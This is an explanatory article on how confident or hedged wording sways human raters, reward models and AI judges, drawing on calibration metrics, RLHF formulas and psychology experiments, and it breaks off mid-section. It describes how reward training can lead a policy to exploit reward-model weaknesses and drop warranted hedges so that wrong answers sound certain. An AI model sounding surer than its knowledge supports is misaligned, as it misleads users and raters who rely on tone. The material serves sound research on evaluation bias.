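# Confident tone and perceived correctness in the judgments of people, reward models and AI judges

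## Confidence markers, preference scores and what counts as a bias

Developers of AI language models need judgments on enormous numbers of model answers, and they get them from three sources. Raters are people paid to score or compare answers. Reward models are neural networks that imitate the raters' choices and give each answer a numerical score. AI judges are language models that evaluate another model's answers. In all three cases, the judgment can depend on how confident an answer sounds as well as on what it claims. Researchers have tried to measure how much a wrong answer gains by sounding sure and how much a right one loses by sounding unsure. The size of these effects matters because developers train new models on the scores, which makes whatever scores well more common in what the models write.

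### One question, six answers

A confidence marker is a word or phrase that signals how sure the speaker is. Markers of certainty ("certainly", "I'm sure") are strengtheners, and markers of doubt ("perhaps", "I think") are hedges. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) took this division from linguistics in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They called hedges "weakeners" and an answer with no marker a "plain statement". Their experiments asked about the capitals of countries that few participants would know, and each wrong answer was the country's largest city other than the capital. For Vanuatu, in the South Pacific, the correct answer was Port Vila and the wrong answer was Luganville.

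| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | The capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. | The capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. |
| Strengthener | I'm certain the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. | I'm certain the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. |
| Hedge | I'm not sure, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Port Vila. | I'm not sure, but maybe the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville. |

Only tone changes down a column, and only correctness changes along a row. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues found that people relied on plain statements about as often as on statements with a strengthener, so readers do not treat the plain statement as a neutral baseline.

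Markers are easy to count with a word list. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a list of hedges such as "might" and "probably" and certainty markers such as "definitely" and "undoubtedly". It ignored any match that came just after a negation, since "not clearly" expresses no certainty. A word list misses confidence expressed in other ways. For example, "Luganville, as any map of Vanuatu shows" contains no listed words but sounds very confident. Assertiveness is how confident a whole answer sounds, with or without markers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) measured it by asking a language model to rate statements from 0 (hesitant, non-committal) to 1 (no room for doubt).

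### From a comparison to a score

To build a reward model, developers show raters a question with two answers and record which one each rater picks. They then take a language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number r, and adjust the network until the numbers predict the picks. The link between numbers and picks is usually the Bradley–Terry formula, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

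P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores predict an even split. A lead of 1 predicts that A wins 73% of the time, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a penalty that grows as the rejected answer's score climbs above the chosen one's. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only differences between scores matter, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. Evidence about tone therefore has to come from gaps between scores rather than from any single score.

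The formula has no term for whether an answer is true. Suppose 100 raters who know nothing about Vanuatu compare the plain Luganville answer with the hedged Port Vila answer, and 60 of them choose Luganville. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, in favour of the wrong city, and a reward model that reproduces this gap fits the data correctly. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often not correct, only better than the alternative. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

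It is also hard to tell from a single choice what the rater liked. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reproduces a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model replied "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update" and advised checking recent sources. The rater chose the second answer, which was more current, more cautious and much longer, so the choice could reflect any of these qualities.

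An AI judge does not have to be trained on raters' choices, although some developers do train models specially for judging. Someone gives a language model instructions, the question and the answers, and it returns a verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Written instructions can therefore steer a judge directly, whereas a reward model's standard comes from its training data. Omissions from the instructions may also matter. Lambert reprints the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an influential early chat evaluation. It includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, but does not mention confident tone.

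Scores then become training. The policy, meaning the language model that developers are training, writes answers to a stock of questions. The reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become likelier. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, because a policy left to chase the score alone may exploit the reward model's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues write the objective, averaged over questions, as

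maximise E[r(x, y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a question, y an answer, π the policy and π_ref the starting model. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact optimum, at which the odds between any two answers to the same question equal their original odds times e^(gap/τ). With the gap of 0.41 from the imagined raters, a τ of 0.1, and a starting model equally likely to give either answer, plain Luganville is about 58 times as likely as hedged Port Vila at the optimum. This ratio is the raters' 60–40 odds raised to the tenth power. Practical training only approximates the optimum, and a policy that can produce the right city may score better still by keeping Port Vila and dropping the "maybe".

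### Calibration

Dropping a hedge does harm only if the doubt was warranted, which calibration measures. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the standard definition, which is that among the answers a model gives with confidence p, a fraction p should be correct. A model that always reports 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated. Calibration is easiest to measure for verbalized confidence, a level the model states in its answer, such as "Confidence: 8" or "I am 80% sure".

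Suppose a model answers 20 questions and gets 12 right. On ten of them it states 90% confidence and is right seven times. On the other ten it states 60% and is right five times. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to bin size:

ECE = Σ (|B| / N) · |accuracy(B) − confidence(B)|
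= (10/20) · |0.7 − 0.9| + (10/20) · |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.15

B is a bin, |B| is the number of answers in it, and N is the total number of answers. The absolute value doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a signed gap, which is mean stated confidence minus accuracy. In the example the gap is +0.15, which means overconfidence because it is positive.

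A well-known flaw of ECE is that a model can bring it to zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer, which doesn't help the reader tell which answers to doubt (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026). Many researchers therefore add the Brier score, the mean of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better on both measures.

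| Stated confidence on the same 20 answers | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on the first ten (seven right), 60% on the rest (five right) | 0.15 | 0.255 |
| 60% on all twenty | 0 | 0.240 |
| 70% on the first ten, 50% on the rest | 0 | 0.230 |

Calibration is separate from accuracy. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-choice questions to 15 models. Random guessing with 25% confidence reported each time would give an expected Brier score of 0.1875. Five models scored worse, including some with reasonable accuracy. Few developers seem to track calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the public reports for nine recent model releases and found that none included it.

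Both measures need a number, so they can't be applied directly to a word like "maybe". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense class hedging as a behavioural signal, separate from verbalized confidence and from the model's internal probabilities, and stress that these signals are not interchangeable. A user normally sees only the text, not the internal probabilities.

### Bias and plain error

A scorer has a tone bias if its score changes when the tone changes and the correctness does not. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general definition. Ideally, a verdict depends only on Q, the qualities of the answers that bear on the task, but it may also depend on Z, features such as tone, length and formatting. Judgment bias is a systematic shift in the verdict when Z changes and Q stays fixed. The paper distinguishes this from judgment error, in which the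 scorer misjudges Q because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability.

A reward model that scores Luganville above Port Vila by the same margin in all three tones is wrong about Vanuatu's capital but has no tone bias. Another model might rank the two plain statements correctly but prefer Luganville when Port Vila comes with "maybe" and Luganville with "I'm certain". That model evidently has the information, but tone overrides it. The test measures only behaviour, so a scorer with no information about Vanuatu would also fail if it treated confidence as weak evidence of truth, even though doing so might be reasonable.

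JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark from the same researchers, excludes errors the judge already made by starting from the pairs it originally got right and reporting the share it gets wrong after the tone changes. If a judge is right on 80 pairs out of 100 and 12 of those flip, the rate is 12/80, or 15%. An erratic judge will flip some verdicts at random, so the benchmark also counts flips from wrong to right, which should be about as common if the flips are only noise. The rewriting makes the better answer less assertive and the worse one more assertive, so a flip doesn't show which change caused it.

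### Two ideals for a scorer

JudgeBiasBench includes tone in Z, along with formatting and flattery. That is surely right for a scorer that measures only correctness. Port Vila is the capital of Vanuatu however hesitantly someone says so, so the scorer should give the three correct answers the same score and the three wrong answers a single lower score. This property is called tone invariance.

Many scorers have a wider job, which is to grade the answer as something a person will read and act on. A reader who meets "maybe Luganville" has some reason to check, and a reader who meets the plain statement has none, so the hedge makes a wrong answer less harmful. On a right answer it only costs the reader time and trust. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, turn this into an ordering:

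r(direct correct) ≥ r(hedged correct) ≥ r(hedged wrong) ≥ r(direct wrong)

A direct answer here is a plain statement, and their hedged version opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They propose the ordering only for a reward model capable of the task, since a model that doesn't know whether Port Vila or Luganville is correct cannot apply it. For answers with an explicit confidence label, they give a matching rule that higher confidence should win if and only if the answer is correct. Applied to strengtheners, the rule would rank an answer with "I'm certain" highest when the city is Port Vila and lowest when it is Luganville.

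A scorer that followed this ordering strictly would count as biased under the simple test, because its scores change with tone. Scorers of whole answers need a narrower test, which counts a tone effect as bias only if it runs in the same direction for right and wrong answers.

The two ideals conflict less than they appear to, because the ordering requires only "at least as high", so a tone-invariant scorer satisfies it with ties at the first and last steps. Scoring direct wrong above hedged wrong is therefore a fault by either standard, as is scoring direct wrong above hedged correct. The second reversal is common enough that Fein and colleagues saw reward models' accuracy fall by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer carried a hedge. Scoring direct correct above hedged correct is a fault only if the scorer is meant to judge correctness alone. An experiment that reports a preference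 for confident answers without separating right answers from wrong ones therefore cannot show whether that preference is a fault. It is less clear whether the ordering is the right target, since it ranks a lucky guess first if the model states it flatly.

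## Why a confident answer looks correct

Someone who knows nothing about Vanuatu and is asked to pick its capital based on two answers, "I'm certain it's Luganville" and "I'm not sure, but maybe it's Port Vila", has little except tone to judge by. Listeners who cannot check a claim usually take the speaker's confidence as evidence of knowledge, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. This is reasonable, because people who know an answer tend to sound surer than people who are guessing. Language models show the same tendency, though weakly. The heuristic becomes less reliable when the speaker has some other reason to sound sure.

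### A rule for people with the same interests

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the confidence heuristic in 1995 as a game-theoretic model, without an experiment. The model assumes that speakers express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners give more weight to claims that sound more confident. Thomas and McFadyen showed mathematically that this rule leads people with common interests and unequal information to the best joint choice. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the model with two friends choosing a restaurant. One has heard from her sister that the cheaper place is much better. The other has heard nothing, and both would rather eat together at the worse place than fail to agree. The informed friend sounds more confident, so the other defers, and both get the better meal without comparing evidence.

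The argument fails when the speaker and listener have no common interest. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who confidently promises a customer that a car will last five more years. The dealer may well know more than the customer, but has a reason to sound confident whatever the car's condition.

To test the model, Pulford and colleagues put 56 students in pairs and showed each pair nine photographs of suspects. Each student also had a police-style composite picture of the culprit, a good likeness for one and a poor likeness for the other. They could talk but not show each other the composites. They earned 40p each for agreeing on the culprit, 20p each for agreeing on an innocent person and nothing for disagreeing. Students with the good likeness persuaded their partner on 61% of trials, and those with the poor one on 32%. In an easier task, judging the sizes of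 shapes, the figures were 86% and 8%. A third experiment found no difference between pairs who talked face to face and pairs who typed messages. The effect evidently doesn't depend on seeing or hearing the other person, so it is relevant to written answers.

However, these experiments varied the evidence, and confidence changed only as a result. A well-informed student could also persuade by describing the composite or by naming an answer first. In the third experiment, the better-informed partner named an answer first on 73% of trials.

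Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, came closer to isolating confidence. They had students evaluate two fictional financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe the design in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers always favoured the same direction, but where the moderate one gave a 65% chance, the extreme one might give 80%. Both therefore got 18 of 24 forecasts right. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the extreme adviser. They also thought the extreme adviser knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had got more forecasts right.

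That last result is the most striking, because the students had seen the outcomes. But another possible explanation is that they liked sharper forecasts. On each of the 18 occasions when the advisers were right, a forecast of 80% was closer to the outcome than a forecast of 65%.

### Unsure advisers and uncertain advice

Gaertig and Simmons (2018) argue in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* that people do not dislike uncertainty as such. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants, many of whom forecast basketball or baseball games after reading advice based on betting odds. Some advisers opened with "I am not sure but". Separately, the advice was either certain ("The Chicago Cubs will win the game") or uncertain ("There is a 57% chance that the Chicago Cubs will win the game").

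Participants marked down advisers who were "not sure", as earlier research would predict, but not advice that was itself uncertain. *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), an economist's blog post, quotes the detailed results. Participants rated a percentage above a flat prediction, and a range of scores no worse than a single score. Asked to choose between an adviser who gave a flat prediction and one who gave an approximate percentage, more than 80% chose the one who gave the percentage. But they rated "probably" below the flat prediction.

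People also act on such advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) reports 12 further studies with 17,615 participants, who made their own forecast and then saw one from an adviser or a statistical model. In the sports studies, participants were about three percentage points more likely to adopt that forecast over their own when its best guess came with a range. The effect is small, but if participants disliked uncertainty, the range should have made them less likely to adopt the forecast.

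It is doubtful how far this applies to an answer about Port Vila. An adviser who says "57%" about tonight's game shows knowledge of the odds, because nobody knows who will win, but a speaker who says "57% Port Vila" shows only that they don't know the capital of Vanuatu, which is a settled fact. Rude (2023) predicted in a talk on experts' forecasts that exact answers would be more credible when the uncertainty is about something knowable, and ranges more credible when it is about chance. Listeners also differ, and *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident forecasters as more expert than highly confident ones. Still, the two expressions that counted against advisers in the 2018 studies, "I am not sure" and "probably", are ordinary hedges that language models also use.

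### What a hedge is worth as evidence

Whether readers should trust the tone of an AI answer depends on how often hedges and errors occur together. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Wrong with Confidence* for five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They asked 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the key name removed, so that "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They did not ask the models to state their confidence. Two raters split the answers, with some overlap, and coded each as right or wrong and as hedged, qualified or assertive in wording. The error rates exclude replies that only declined or asked for clarification.

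Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. Unhedged answers are those the raters did not code as hedged, including both plain statements and answers with weak hedges such as "likely".

Suppose that a reader sees one hedged and one unhedged answer, knows that exactly one is right, and has no other information. Suppose also that the two answers' errors are independent. There are two ways for exactly one to be right:

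hedged wrong, unhedged right: 0.640 × 0.598 = 0.383
hedged right, unhedged wrong: 0.360 × 0.402 = 0.145

P(unhedged is right) = 0.383 / (0.383 + 0.145) ≈ 73%

So it makes sense for this reader to choose the unhedged answer. A reader who knows something about the subject should give tone less weight. Someone who is 80% sure of Port Vila before noticing the tone has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. If the answer Port Vila is hedged and Luganville is not, those odds are divided by about 2.6 (0.383/0.145), which still leaves Port Vila at 60%. On these figures, tone should change a reader's choice only if they were less than 73% sure of it to begin with.

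The cue is also absent most of the time. Only 24.7% of wrong answers carried a hedge, against 11.1% of right ones, so 75.3% of errors came without a warning. If someone drew one wrong and one right answer at random from the whole collection, these rates imply the following mix:

| Which answer carries a hedge | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the wrong one | 22% |
| Only the right one | 8% |
| Both | 3% |
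| Neither | 67% |

The two answers differ in tone in only 30% of pairs. A reader who picks the more confident answer in those pairs and guesses at random in the rest would be right about 57% of the time. Sadi and colleagues report nearly the same result using all three levels of wording, with an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.56. AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer sounds less sure than a random right one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 means that wording doesn't help tell them apart.

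The absence of a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is correct. About 44% of all attempted answers were wrong, and the error rate for unhedged answers was only four percentage points lower.

The cue was weaker when the question left out the key name, which is also when a warning would have been most useful. Calculated separately, the figure in favour of the unhedged answer was 76% for complete questions and 66% for those missing the name. When the name was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time and otherwise mostly guessed.

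### Two answers to the same question

The 73% comes from answers to many different questions, but someone comparing two answers is usually comparing answers to the same question. Hard questions produce both more errors and more hedges, so combining answers to different questions can make the cue look more reliable than it is.

Imagine that models get 20% of easy questions wrong and hedge 5% of their answers to them. On hard questions they get 70% wrong and hedge 35%. Imagine too that a hedge carries no further information, so that among answers to easy questions the hedged ones are wrong exactly as often as the rest, and likewise for hard questions. With 200 answers to each kind, the counts are:

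| | Hedged | Wrong among hedged | Unhedged | Wrong among unhedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 2 | 190 | 38 |
| Hard | 70 | 49 | 130 | 91 |
| All | 80 | 51 (64%) | 320 | 129 (40%) |

The bottom row reproduces the published error rates almost exactly. But there a hedge would only show that the question was hard, which is equally true for two answers to the same question. The unhedged answer would then be right 50% of the time instead of 73%.

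The real cue seems to be more accurate than that. Sadi and colleagues fitted a regression that gives each question and each model its own baseline rate of hedging, and found that the odds of a hedge were 2.45 times as high for wrong answers as for right ones, compared with about 2.6 in the pooled data. If one of two answers to a question is right and only one is hedged, an odds ratio of 2.45 means the unhedged answer is the right one about 71% of the time (95% confidence interval 60% to 80%). This may still be too high, because the regression assumes that a question's tendency to attract hedges is unrelated to how often models get it wrong, which is in doubt.

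The two answers in a pair often come from different models, which may hedge at different rates. Gemma 4 31B hedged 39% of its wrong answers, while Nemotron 3 Super hedged 18%. When models differ this much, a hedge may be better evidence of which model wrote an answer than of whether the answer is right.

### When sounding sure pays

All these figures describe speakers at the time they were measured. A speaker who gains from sounding sure can do so without learning anything, which changes the figures. Saying "certainly" takes no effort, and Sah and colleagues point out that many professional advisers earn money when people follow their advice, whether or not it is accurate.

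If the models in Sadi's experiment dropped half their hedges at random, from right and wrong answers alike, the remaining hedges would be almost as informative as before. When only one answer in a pair of right and wrong answers was hedged, the unhedged one would be right about 71% of the time. But only 17% of pairs would differ in this way, down from 30%, and 88% of errors would carry no hedge. If the models instead dropped hedges only from wrong answers, until they hedged right and wrong answers equally often, hedging would no longer help a listener tell which answer was right. A listener who trusted it as much as before would be no more accurate than someone tossing a coin, despite being much more confident.

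A person can give a confident wrong answer without being dishonest. Wixted and Wells (2017) describe how an investigating officer might tell a witness who had just identified a suspect with low confidence that it was clearly the right decision. The witness would be more confident when next asked, and by the trial a jury could hear an identification that was honest, highly confident and mistaken. The officer's approval would have raised the witness's confidence without adding any evidence about the crime, and training on human approval can do something similar to a language model.

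### When the listener finds out

Listeners can discount a speaker's confidence if they learn how often the speaker is right. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), a single exposed error was enough to make them do so. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes the experiment. Forty-eight students read one of four versions of a trial transcript, in which a witness to a campus theft was either certain or unsure and either did or did not make an error about when the thief left. Students found the certain witness more credible when there was no error, but the unsure witness more credible when there was one.

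In a second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident and at first believed the confident witness over the hesitant one. They then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, though only the confident one had been sure. After that, they believed the hesitant witness over the confident one.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney infer from related experiments that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they see evidence of how well the two match. People appear to get better at using this evidence with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, five- and six-year-olds used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults judged informants less favorably when their confidence did not match their accuracy.

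Price and Stone's students had feedback too and still preferred the overconfident adviser. Sah and colleagues suspected that the difference lay in how easily people could check the adviser's accuracy, so they varied this. Their participants estimated people's weight from a photograph of the head and shoulders. An adviser who had supposedly seen the whole body then gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged either 95% or 30%. The adviser was either right or wrong on five photographs in a row.

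In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight each time. On a five-point credibility scale, they rated the confident adviser above the unconfident one when both were right (4.00 against 3.67) and below when both were wrong (2.23 against 2.84). Sah and colleagues also measured persuasion by dividing the distance a participant's estimate moved by the distance from the first estimate to the advice, so 1 means the participant fully adopted the advice. Accurate advisers scored 0.84 and inaccurate ones 0.54. Stated confidence made no clear difference to persuasion, even though it lowered the credibility of inaccurate advisers.

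In the second study, 377 participants received free feedback, received no feedback, or could buy feedback for one prize-lottery ticket per photograph. The study measured average persuasion.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Unconfident adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For sale | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Without feedback, participants rated right and wrong advisers as equally accurate and followed the confident adviser's advice almost completely. They were somewhat more cautious when rating credibility, giving the confident adviser 3.54, well below the 4.41 given to a confident adviser when feedback showed that every answer was right.

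When feedback was for sale, 56% of participants never bought any. Among them, persuasion was 0.83 for the confident adviser and 0.42 for the unconfident one, but this comparison is less secure than the randomized ones because these participants chose not to buy. Confidence also discouraged checking. Participants bought feedback for an average of 0.63 of the five photographs when the adviser sounded confident and 1.58 when the adviser sounded unsure. The adviser's accuracy made no difference to how often they checked.

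## How people judge confident and hedged AI answers

Most people in the adviser experiments could not check what they heard. Raters of AI answers can usually check them on the internet, and may have instructions to look for mistakes, but they still report fewer mistakes in answers that sound confident. When one study showed people the correct answer, tone made no difference, which suggests that the effort of checking matters. Users who only want an answer have less reason than raters to check.

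### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, first asked what an overall quality score measures. They collected 900 texts, mostly from language models, that summarised news articles, described products or explained how to do something. One group of crowdworkers checked each text for ten types of error, and a separate group scored it from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

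The crowdworkers also had trouble judging one quality at a time. As an attention check, some items included a text that answered a different request. Being off topic doesn't make a text less factual, and the instructions asked workers to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in the off-topic texts. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their judgment of the facts, and a confident tone might also affect it by creating a good impression.

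In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the tone of five models' answers. Some instructions told the models to answer authoritatively, like someone very knowledgeable, and others to answer cautiously, like someone unfamiliar with the topic. The researchers also asked for simple or complex language, and collected some answers without any of these instructions. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of the 1,500 answers, a second looked for errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers themselves checked 300 answers for each type of error to estimate the true error rates.

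The table shows how often each group reported a factual error, leaving out answers that were refusals.

| Instruction about tone | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

With no instruction about tone, crowdworkers marked errors at about a fifth of the researchers' rate. The share was less than a tenth for assertive answers and more than half for cautious ones. Several workers marked each answer and the most common verdict counted, so an error that only one of them noticed was left out. This lowers the crowdworkers' rates overall, but the same rule applied to every tone.

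The crowdworkers reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. Hosking and colleagues noticed that cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. If the crowdworkers had caught the same fifth of errors as before, they would have reported errors in under 3% of the cautious answers, not 7.1%.

However, the instructions changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model normally gave a recipe. Under the cautious instruction, it wrote that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make regular gin instead. The cautious instruction also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. Comparing the crowdworkers with the researchers accounts for such changes in content only if the researchers' marks are accurate. The researchers knew the hypothesis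 and concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased.

The samples were also small. The researchers' percentages fit 12 errors in 59 ordinary answers, 6 in 48 cautious ones and 14 in 57 assertive ones. The difference between cautious and assertive answers could be due to chance. The evidence that crowdworkers missed more errors in assertive answers is somewhat stronger. The error rate they found was 22 percentage points below the researchers' for assertive answers and 5 points below for cautious ones. By a rough calculation, that 17-point difference has a margin of error of about 15 points.

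Two other results suggest that tone is the cause. Hosking and colleagues also sorted the answers by how assertive the third group had found them, regardless of the hidden instruction, and the more assertive answers again had fewer reported errors. Complex language did not significantly change the number of factual errors that crowdworkers reported, so not everything that sounds expert has this effect.

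Assertiveness also correlated strongly with overall quality scores, at 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. This doesn't show that tone raised the scores, since people may find an answer assertive partly because it is good. The hidden instructions provide a little more evidence about the effect of tone. The assertive instruction raised scores slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest scores. Sounding unsure therefore seems to have lowered scores more than sounding sure raised them, although some of the cautious answers, like the one about gin, were also less useful.

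### Hedges in preference data

Reward models learn from choices between two answers, so the effect of tone on those choices matters more for training than its effect on error reports. Zhou and colleagues counted confidence markers in four datasets used to train an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project. One dataset has "synthetic" in its name, so some of the choices may not come from people.

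| Texts containing | Among chosen texts | Among rejected texts | Share of these texts that lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | 52.9% |
| A strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 52.0% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of certainty. Texts with a hedge and texts with a strengthener both lost slightly more often than they won, and both differences are statistically significant. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain texts 9% more often than texts with a strengthener. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than texts with a strengthener.

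The second half of this conclusion is better supported than the first. If plain texts beat hedges and strengtheners by the same margin, hedges and strengtheners should win about equally often against each other, so the case for an extra penalty on doubt depends mostly on the direct comparison between them. The effects are also small. Plain texts won between 52% and 55% of the time, depending on how one reads "9% more often". Those win rates correspond to a reward-model score gap of only 0.1 to 0.2, although a reward model trained on this data penalised hedges much more heavily.

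The counts also can't show that tone caused the choices, because they don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A modest preference for correct answers could produce the whole imbalance. Suppose that models hedged 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of right ones, as in Sadi and colleagues' experiment, and that each pair contained one right and one wrong answer. Raters who ignored tone and picked the right answer about 58% of the time would then reject 52.9% of hedged answers, the same share as in the table. This is only an illustration, because the real datasets contain different models and tasks, including summaries.

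Later work sometimes overstates what this evidence shows. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites Zhou and colleagues for the claim that raters often prefer confident-sounding answers regardless of correctness. The experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence for that claim because it at least compares tone with an estimate of the true error rate.

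The two studies measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A model can follow an instruction to be assertive without using strengtheners such as "I'm certain". One assertive answer about sloe gin opened with "Sure!" and then gave the recipe as fact. Such an answer consists mostly of plain statements, which also did best in the preference data. Raters may like answers that sound sure without particularly liking strengtheners.

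### With the correct answer on the screen

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) includes a small test in which tone had almost no effect on people's accuracy. Nine proficient English speakers marked AI answers to factual questions as correct or incorrect, using reference answers. Three people judged 100 plain answers, three judged the same answers with strengtheners, and three judged them with hedges. Accuracy was 87.3% for both plain answers and strengtheners and 87.0% for hedges, a difference of one judgment out of the 300 made for each tone.

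The test is too small to rule out a modest effect. Even if all the judgments were independent, the margin of error on a difference between two tones would be about five percentage points. The markers also agreed less about hedged answers, with a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.79 for plain statements. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. Still, a strong bias against hedges should have been visible in overall accuracy, because about 85% of the answers in the full benchmark were correct, and marking down hedged answers regardless of content would have caused many more mistakes than it prevented. Several AI judges did lose accuracy on correct answers with hedges.

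Marking with a reference answer still takes some judgment. One question in the benchmark asks when jelly beans became associated with Easter. The reference answer is the 1930s, and the benchmark counts the model's answer, the early 20th century, as correct. But markers didn't need to know anything about Easter. The researchers chose questions with reference answers so that people's own knowledge wouldn't affect the results. This meant they didn't test how people judge answers without a reference, which is when tone should matter most.

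### How much depends on checking

Tone may sway people mainly when checking is hard, which would explain both results. The crowdworkers who looked for factual errors had to search the web, and they had little incentive to search for long. They earned £0.60 to check a pair of answers for seven types of error. Median pay was above £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. The nine markers only had to compare an answer with a reference.

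But the two studies also differ in answer length, type of task and how they changed the tone. Better evidence comes from experiments that make checking easier and change nothing else. Sah and colleagues ran such an experiment with human advisers. Stated confidence had a large effect on persuasion without feedback, but no clear effect when feedback was free.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) did something similar with an AI partner in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. In their puzzle, a person called the Helper sees a target pattern and tells an AI Worker which pieces to place. The Worker can't see the target, and many of the 24 pieces it sees look alike, so a request for "the pink piece" may fit several of them. The Worker often picks the wrong one without mentioning any doubt.

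In the main experiment, 210 participants read recorded exchanges and judged the Worker's moves from the Helper's position. One group saw only the Worker's original messages and accepted 79% of correct moves and 78% of wrong ones, so they could not tell them apart. Another group, which could also see the board, accepted 65% of correct moves and 30% of wrong ones. The two groups rated how confident the Worker sounded at 86 and 83 out of 100, respectively. The confident tone evidently didn't stop people from rejecting a move when they could see what the Worker had done.

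Some of the crowdworkers' results don't fit this explanation well. Hosking and colleagues asked them to look for repetition, which anyone can spot without a search engine. Crowdworkers reported repetition in 3.2% of ordinary answers, and the researchers in 5.1%. In assertive answers, crowdworkers reported it in 1.2% and the researchers in 10.5%. That 10.5% is only about six answers, but there was a similar gap for statements that misrepresented the user's request, which was also on the screen. Crowdworkers reported these in 2.6% of assertive answers, and the researchers in 19.3%.

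Even when evidence is available, people have to look for it, and a confident answer may give them less reason to. Sah and colleagues' participants bought less feedback when the adviser sounded sure. Tone made no difference when people had a short reference answer, perhaps because it left them little to look for. A list of specific errors may help for the same reason. Crowdworkers who had looked for particular errors gave quality scores that were more closely related to those errors than the scores of workers without a list.

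### Whether users rely on the answer

A user, unlike a rater, can act on an answer without judging it. Zhou and colleagues studied this choice with a trivia game about the capitals of obscure countries. Participants saw a question and the opening words of a reply from an AI agent named Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the city, so they had only the wording to guide them. They then chose to rely on Marvin or to look up the answer later.

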